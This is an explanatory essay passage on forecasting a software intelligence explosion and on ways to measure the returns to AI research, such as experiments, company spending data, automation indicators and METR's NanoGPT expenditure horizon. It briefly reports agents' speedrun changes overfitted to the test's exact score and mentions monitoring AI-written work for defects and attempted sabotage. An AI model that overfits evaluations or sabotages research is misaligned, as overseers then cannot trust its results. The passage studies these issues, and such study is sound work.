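Surveys provide a weak check on the models. In a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) surveyed eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting other events. It asked them how likely it was that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018, a threefold acceleration. The median estimate was 20 per cent among the specialists and 8 per cent among the superforecasters.

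The groups' medians were close, at 20.5 and 18 per cent, when they imagined AI beating human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The specialists thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, which is close to Davidson and Houlden's 60 per cent. Some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. These numbers are only suggestive, because there were only 18 participants and some seem to have understood the questions differently.

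Past surveys have underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews an earlier tournament that included four AI benchmarks. Superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7 per cent to the results AI later achieved, and specialists 24.6 per cent. For a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, superforecasters gave 2.3 per cent and specialists 8.6 per cent. This is a reason to think the superforecasters' 8 per cent for a threefold acceleration is too low. But benchmark scores can rise quickly without any feedback loop, so these errors aren't strong evidence about what happens after research is automated.

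The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of every occupation. Forecasters' recent accuracy doesn't help much in choosing between these decades-long timelines and much shorter ones. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

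## Research programmes for building a better theory

Takeoff forecasts differ mainly in their assumptions about quantities that nobody has measured well, such as how far extra labour can make up for a shortage of experiments. Researchers have proposed several ways to measure these quantities, including testing theories against human evolution and asking AI companies for their accounts.

### Yudkowsky's growth curves

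Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute set out an early plan in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) for studying how much an AI system gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. He called this gain the return on cognitive reinvestment.

He used the first nuclear reactor, which started up in Chicago in 1942, to explain why growth data alone can't answer this. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came out late. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had alone multiplied by 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Enrico Fermi, who ran the experiment, could predict when the reaction would sustain itself because he understood uranium atoms. Someone who only extended the curve of past readings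 might have kept adding uranium until it was too late to control the reaction.

Yudkowsky wanted a similar understanding of AI and proposed three steps toward it. Researchers would first turn each existing view into explicit curves relating work invested to improvement gained, and state which historical facts rule out which curves. They would then combine the views in one model and tabulate which assumptions lead to which outcomes. The last and hardest step would be to start from a very broad set of curves, give simpler ones a higher initial probability, update those probabilities on the historical evidence, and calculate forecasts from the result.

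Yudkowsky used human evolution as one of his main tests. If each step up in intelligence took ten times as much work as the last, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* should have taken about ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. It didn't, so he would reject that assumption, though he calls this version of the argument incredibly oversimplified. He also acknowledges a selection problem. Only planets where evolution produced intelligence have anyone to look back on it, so intelligence may be much harder to reach than our own history suggests.

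Economic history seems to be evidence against an intelligence explosion. The world economy has grown only roughly exponentially for decades, even though intelligent people reinvest their discoveries in it. Yudkowsky answers that people have never been able to use those discoveries to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI system could do the equivalent. He learned from the history of computing not to expect such a model to predict dates. In 2008, supercomputers reached the computing power that the roboticist Hans Moravec thought would equal a human brain. This was earlier than Moravec had predicted, but human-level AI didn't follow.

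Yudkowsky thought that even a completed model would give only a few yes-or-no answers. He posed the problem without solving it, and estimated that building the model would take at least as much work as a PhD thesis. Much of the later work based on Jones's equation amounts to his first step, using data on research instead of fossils. Yudkowsky also admitted that he already expected the answer to be yes, and that if a model's answer was no, he would probably look for a mistake in it. This is a good reason for people who disagree with him to help choose the tests.

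### What his critics answered

Yudkowsky's best-known opponent was the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI to speed up the whole economy gradually, without any one system pulling far ahead. Hanson and Yudkowsky began their debate in 2008 and later collected it in a book that reprints the 2013 report. Hanson objected to the method, arguing that new abstractions are easy to invent, so people should rely on them only after they have worked in many familiar cases, which do not exist for self-improving minds.

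An economist on Econlib (2013) made a similar point: "Observation is a better way to learn about the world than imagination." He added that self-reinforcing processes eventually level off, which is true but doesn't help much with forecasting unless someone can say at what level.

Other readers noticed that the report contained little about the most relevant evidence, the returns on past AI research. One argued that an AI system as capable as all the world's AI researchers together would only match their present pace, and that making it 10 per cent smarter would make progress 10 per cent faster. That is steady exponential growth, the case in which r equals 1. This reader only assumed that value, but r is the right quantity to measure, and economists have since concentrated on it. Another reader saw no reason to expect one smooth curve to describe intelligence from far below the human level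 to far above it, a criticism that applies equally to Jones's equation.

### Experiments with data, compute and scale

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill argued that researchers had already learned most of what they could from applying theory and statistics to existing data. They proposed experiments because the inputs all grew together in the historical record, whereas an experimenter can change one input and hold the others constant.

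One experiment would isolate the role of data by training old and new algorithms on old and new datasets. Patel and Han have since done this at small scale and found that data contributed more than model design. A second experiment would test whether algorithms that help in small training runs still help in large ones, as Gundlach and colleagues did for runs of up to about 10<sup>17</sup> operations. If they do, a company can search for improvements using small runs, and a shortage of experimental compute matters less. But testing this at the frontier requires a frontier training run, which only a few companies can afford.

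The most ambitious proposal is to give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measure how much each group discovers. In ordinary data, researchers with more compute may also be better researchers or work for better-run companies. Random assignment removes this confounding, so the experiment can show how strongly discovery depends on compute. Measuring how well labour can replace compute requires varying both.

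Cunningham and colleagues would like companies to run such an experiment but concede that it would be expensive. A cheaper version would use AI agents as the labour. The cheapest option would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If the product of the first two answers equals the third, the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 1. If the product is smaller, σ is below 1 and the scarcer input becomes a bottleneck. The table shows the answers implied by the CES function, assuming equal weights and no duplicated work.

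| σ | Twice the researchers | Twice the compute | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33× | 1.33× | 2× |
| 1 | 1.41× | 1.41× | 2× |
| 2 | 1.46× | 1.46× | 2× |

Managers cannot be expected to guess accurately enough to distinguish a 1.33-fold rise in the pace of research from a 1.41-fold rise. A randomised trial that only doubled the number of researchers could not reliably distinguish them either, because discoveries are irregular and teams in the same company copy one another's successes. With a hundred times as many researchers, the pace would rise 2-fold, 10-fold or 30-fold depending on σ. A useful experiment therefore has to change the amount of labour enormously, which is practical only with AI agents.

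A commenter on Ho and Whitfill's proposal would rather researchers study the tasks that AI would have to take over. They would find out what stops AI from doing those tasks, such as its need for many examples or its inability to keep learning on the job, and measure how fast those obstacles are shrinking. The commenter also doubts that new experiments would produce data that machine-learning research doesn't already have.

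The second doubt now looks mistaken, given what Patel and Han found. The first is more serious. Knowing the obstacles would help to predict when AI can automate research, but not whether progress would then speed up or slow down, which depends on the returns to research and the supply of compute. Tadepalli ranks the rate of efficiency progress first among the uncertainties, which also suggests that studying tasks alone wouldn't settle the larger question.

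### What a company's spending reveals

Cunningham and colleagues want to estimate the strength of the feedback loop from figures that companies already keep. To calculate the returns to research, they need the growth rate of research effort, which combines people, experiments and the compute that runs AI researchers. They weight each input by its share of spending.

The reasoning is that a company trying to get its research done as cheaply as possible will spend until the last dollar achieves the same in every use. If a dollar achieved more on chips than on salaries, the company would buy more chips. Let X be the amount of an input, p its price, and M the extra research that one more unit of it would produce. At the lowest cost, M equals p multiplied by some number m that is the same for every input. If doubling all the inputs doubles research effort R, then R equals the sum of MX over all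 inputs, which is m times total spending. Therefore

elasticity of R = MX / R = mpX / (m × total spending) = share of spending

The assumption about doubling is harmless here because the exponent λ accounts for any loss from researchers duplicating one another's work. The table shows the calculation for an imaginary company, with growth expressed as a continuous yearly rate.

| Input | Share of spending | Growth in a year | Growth rate | Contribution |
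|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 1.5× | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| Experiments | 50% | 3× | 1.10 | 0.55 |
| Running AI researchers | 10% | 10× | 2.30 | 0.23 |
| Research effort | 100% | 2.6× | – | 0.94 |

If the company's algorithmic efficiency triples in the same year and is growing steadily, r is 1.10 divided by 0.94, or 1.17. An outsider who knew only about the people and the experiments would estimate r at 1.39. A small but fast-growing input can therefore change the estimate considerably, and outsiders have almost no data on this one.

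A company could also publish its total research spending, and outsiders would adjust it for changes in input prices. The company would have to construct a price index for this, because none exists for AI research and compute gets cheaper every year while wages don't.

### When spending shares mislead

Spending shares no longer equal elasticities if something stops the company from buying what it wants. Suppose it wants to spend $50 million on people and $50 million on chips, but can find only $25 million worth of good researchers. People then account for a third of its spending, although their elasticity is still a half if σ is 1. Long waits for chips would bias the shares in the other direction.

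Companies can also be wrong about what each input contributes, and Cunningham and colleagues note that the shares then reflect what the company believes. They still consider the shares informative, since the company has better information than anyone else. But a company's beliefs may be least reliable for AI agents, which change every few months and which companies are still learning to use.

The most serious limitation is that an input's share of spending indicates its elasticity only at the present mix of inputs. If a company splits its spending evenly between labour and experimental compute, each has an elasticity of 50 per cent. If labour then grows tenfold while compute stays fixed, labour's elasticity falls to 9 per cent if σ is 0.5, stays at 50 per cent if σ is 1, and rises to 76 per cent if σ is 2. The company's accounts before the change would be identical in all three cases. Spending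 data can therefore improve estimates of past returns, but they can't replace experiments as a guide to what a very large AI workforce would achieve.

### How much better models help research

The effect of better models on research effort is the hardest part of the loop to measure. Cunningham and colleagues suggest estimating it indirectly from spending. They treat a better model as a larger number of weaker ones, and infer from older studies that one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index is equivalent to 15 to 30 per cent more AI researchers. Multiplying this percentage by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers gives the increase in research effort per point.

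Their calibration requires an increase of about 15 per cent per point for an explosion, which is a demanding condition. At the upper estimate of 30 per cent, a company would have to devote about half of its research spending to running AI researchers. At the lower estimate of 15 per cent, even all of its research spending would not quite be enough. Anthropic estimated the share at only 12 per cent of research compute for a week in July. However, the 15 to 30 per cent range comes from combining two studies of different tasks and older models. Spending may also lag well behind the value of agents if companies are slow to adopt them.

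A randomised trial would be more direct. Few developers will now join a study that makes them work without AI, but a company could randomly assign teams to its newest model or an older one. If the loop were at the threshold and the models were eight points apart, research effort would be about three times as high with the newer model, a difference large enough to detect even with noisy measurements. Teams with the older model would work more slowly, which the company may be unwilling to accept in a close race.

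The full list of requests covers every connection in the model. These are the main ones:

| Quantity | What outsiders have | What companies could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Estimates based on uncertain training compute | Training compute since 2024, and efficiency at several scales |
| People | Total staff numbers | Researchers and engineers separately, by seniority |
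| Experiments | Estimates for single years | Spending by research area over time |
| Running AI researchers | Almost nothing | Spending by research area over time |
| Effect of better models | Surveys of staff | Randomised trials, and agents' results on real training problems |
| AI's weaknesses in research | Small outside studies | Open-ended interviews with staff |
| Training data | Very few estimates | Spending on data |

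The programme's main result so far is the calibration suggesting that the loop can't yet sustain itself. Its obstacle is secrecy, since the most useful figures would also reveal to competitors how a company does its research.

### Indicators of automation

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 indicators of how far AI has taken over research, how fast AI is progressing, and whether people can still oversee the work. Several overlap with the requests above, including staff numbers, the distribution of compute, and compute's share of research spending. Others are new, such as software that records how researchers divide their time between doing research themselves and directing or checking AI.

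Most of the indicators are ambiguous on their own. Compute's share of spending should rise as AI replaces people, but it also rises when a company trains a larger model. Staff numbers might fall with automation, or they might rise while people are still needed for steps that AI can't do. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading the indicators together. For instance, if compute for internal AI agents grew relative to compute for serving customers, that would help to distinguish automation from ordinary growth.

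The indicators of oversight are also relevant to the theory. Burtsev's formula requires the fraction of each improvement that survives testing, which nobody has measured. Chan and colleagues suggest recording how often AI-written work proves defective, how serious the faults are, and how long they take to find. These records would be a reasonable starting point for estimating that fraction.

Most of the indicators can only show automation after it has happened, and they could miss the most important change. Suppose AI does 95 per cent of a project in almost no time and people do the rest at their old speed, so the project goes 20 times as fast as it would without AI. If AI then takes over half of the remaining work, the automated share rises only from 95 to 97.5 per cent, but the project goes 40 times as fast as it would without AI.

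It is also unclear what anyone should do when an indicator rises. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) observes that two companies, one of them Anthropic, report some of these figures, but neither has proposed a value at which it would limit automation. A model of the feedback loop could help by estimating how much research effort must increase with each point of capability for acceleration to sustain itself. A measured gain of, for example, 10 per cent per point could then be compared with that estimate, whereas it means little alone.

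Some of the indicators are easy to collect because companies already count their staff and track their compute, and outsiders can estimate parts of both. Measuring defects or attempted sabotage would require new monitoring systems. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report the most sensitive figures confidentially to governments, which could publish totals for the whole industry. Outsiders would still find it hard to check the figures, and a company that feared regulation might understate how much it had automated.

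### The expenditure horizon

METR developed the "expenditure horizon", a measure that needs no company data. It is the budget at which an agent achieves the same improvement on a problem as people would with the same money. Unlike the time horizon, it includes the cost of experiments and counts partial progress.

METR tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, and values the contest's public history because it allows agents to be compared with years of human progress. METR estimates that cutting the training time by a further 1 per cent would cost $2,500 in human labour. This figure rests mainly on six records by the two contributors it interviewed, which took about 140 hours in total and cut the training time by 9.8 per cent, or about 14 hours for each 1 per cent. METR assumed 16 hours at $150 an hour and rounded the result. The true cost could be much higher, because one contributor reported about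 500 further hours of thinking and discussion over the year, compared with METR's estimate of 1,650 hours for everyone's work on the contest since 2024.

The agents ran for up to five days on 32 chips, and experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost. Retesting showed that Claude Opus 4.8 had improved the record by about 1.5 per cent and GPT-5.5 by about 1 per cent. The agents' expenditure horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work.

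| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Once an agent has stopped improving, its horizon is roughly its total gain multiplied by the price of human work, so doubling the price doubles the horizon. The percentage gains are therefore easier to interpret than the dollar figures. Even the percentages somewhat overstate the agents' progress, because the contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth only about 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's. He liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, but described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". Some of the changes worked only because they were fitted to the exact score that ended the test.

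Newer models do better. In Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, a set of 153 runs on a related contest about training methods, Claude Fable 5 covered 82 per cent of the distance from the starting score to the target, and Opus 4.8 covered 39 per cent. These scores suggest that METR's July figures are already out of date, but they don't give an expenditure horizon because they don't compare agents with people at equal cost.

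In METR's human data, the effort needed for each further 1 per cent improvement surprisingly hardly changed as the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. In Jones's equation, this means that β is close to zero and ideas were not getting harder to find, which would make r enormous. METR doubts that the pattern would hold over a wider range, and earlier data support that doubt. Before January 2025, when contributors were mostly importing known techniques, a 1 per cent gain cost about $200, less than a tenth of the later figure. The estimates also leave out the work of outside researchers whose papers inspired some of the records.

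The measure will stop working if agents become better value than people at every budget, because the two curves will no longer cross. METR would then report how much each additional dollar spent on agents achieves, which is the quantity needed to model an explosion. The measure also leaves out people and agents working together, although most AI-assisted research is now done that way.

### From small models to an automated lab

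The programmes differ most in what they need from companies and in how far their results would apply once AI does the research.

| Programme | Main cost | Needed from companies | Main doubt about an automated lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's growth curves | A few researchers' time | Nothing | Evolution and economies may not resemble AI research |
| Small training experiments | Modest amounts of compute | Nothing | Results may change with scale |
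| Randomised budgets | Compute, and researchers' time | Full cooperation, if done at the frontier | Budgets may vary too little |
| Spending data | Little beyond existing accounts | Secret figures | Elasticities change with the mix of inputs |
| Automation indicators | From simple counts to new monitoring systems | Mostly secret figures | The last bottleneck may not show |
| Expenditure horizon | About $10,000 a run | Whether the model trained on the problem | Small models and cheap tests |

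NanoGPT shows why results from small models are hard to apply to larger ones. The contributors METR interviewed had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on compute across all their records, and one said that "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." A training run that takes less than two minutes can't show whether a company would run short of chips for frontier experiments. The contest also fixes the target score, and *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* stresses that new algorithms bring larger benefits as the scale of training grows. Agents might therefore look weak on NanoGPT because the gains left at that scale are small, or strong because testing ideas costs so little.

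Company data come from research at full scale, but they cover only a narrow range of growth in labour. Staff numbers at the leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year, while an explosion might multiply research labour by thousands within months. The experiment that uses AI agents as labour is probably the best way to fill this gap. A company could assign 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents to the same real training problem, with the same compute for experiments each time. If progress levelled off at 100 agents, the company could repeat the test with ten times the experimental compute. A large improvement would suggest that compute was the bottleneck, while little change would suggest that the work was hard to divide.

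The results would apply only to the agents tested, and a later model with better research taste might make much better use of the same chips. They also could not show whether growth would ever become infinite, since Ord's theorem rules out learning that from any limited range. But they would narrow the spread of forecasts for the first year after automation, because most of that spread depends on how much the first large AI workforce can do with its initial chips.
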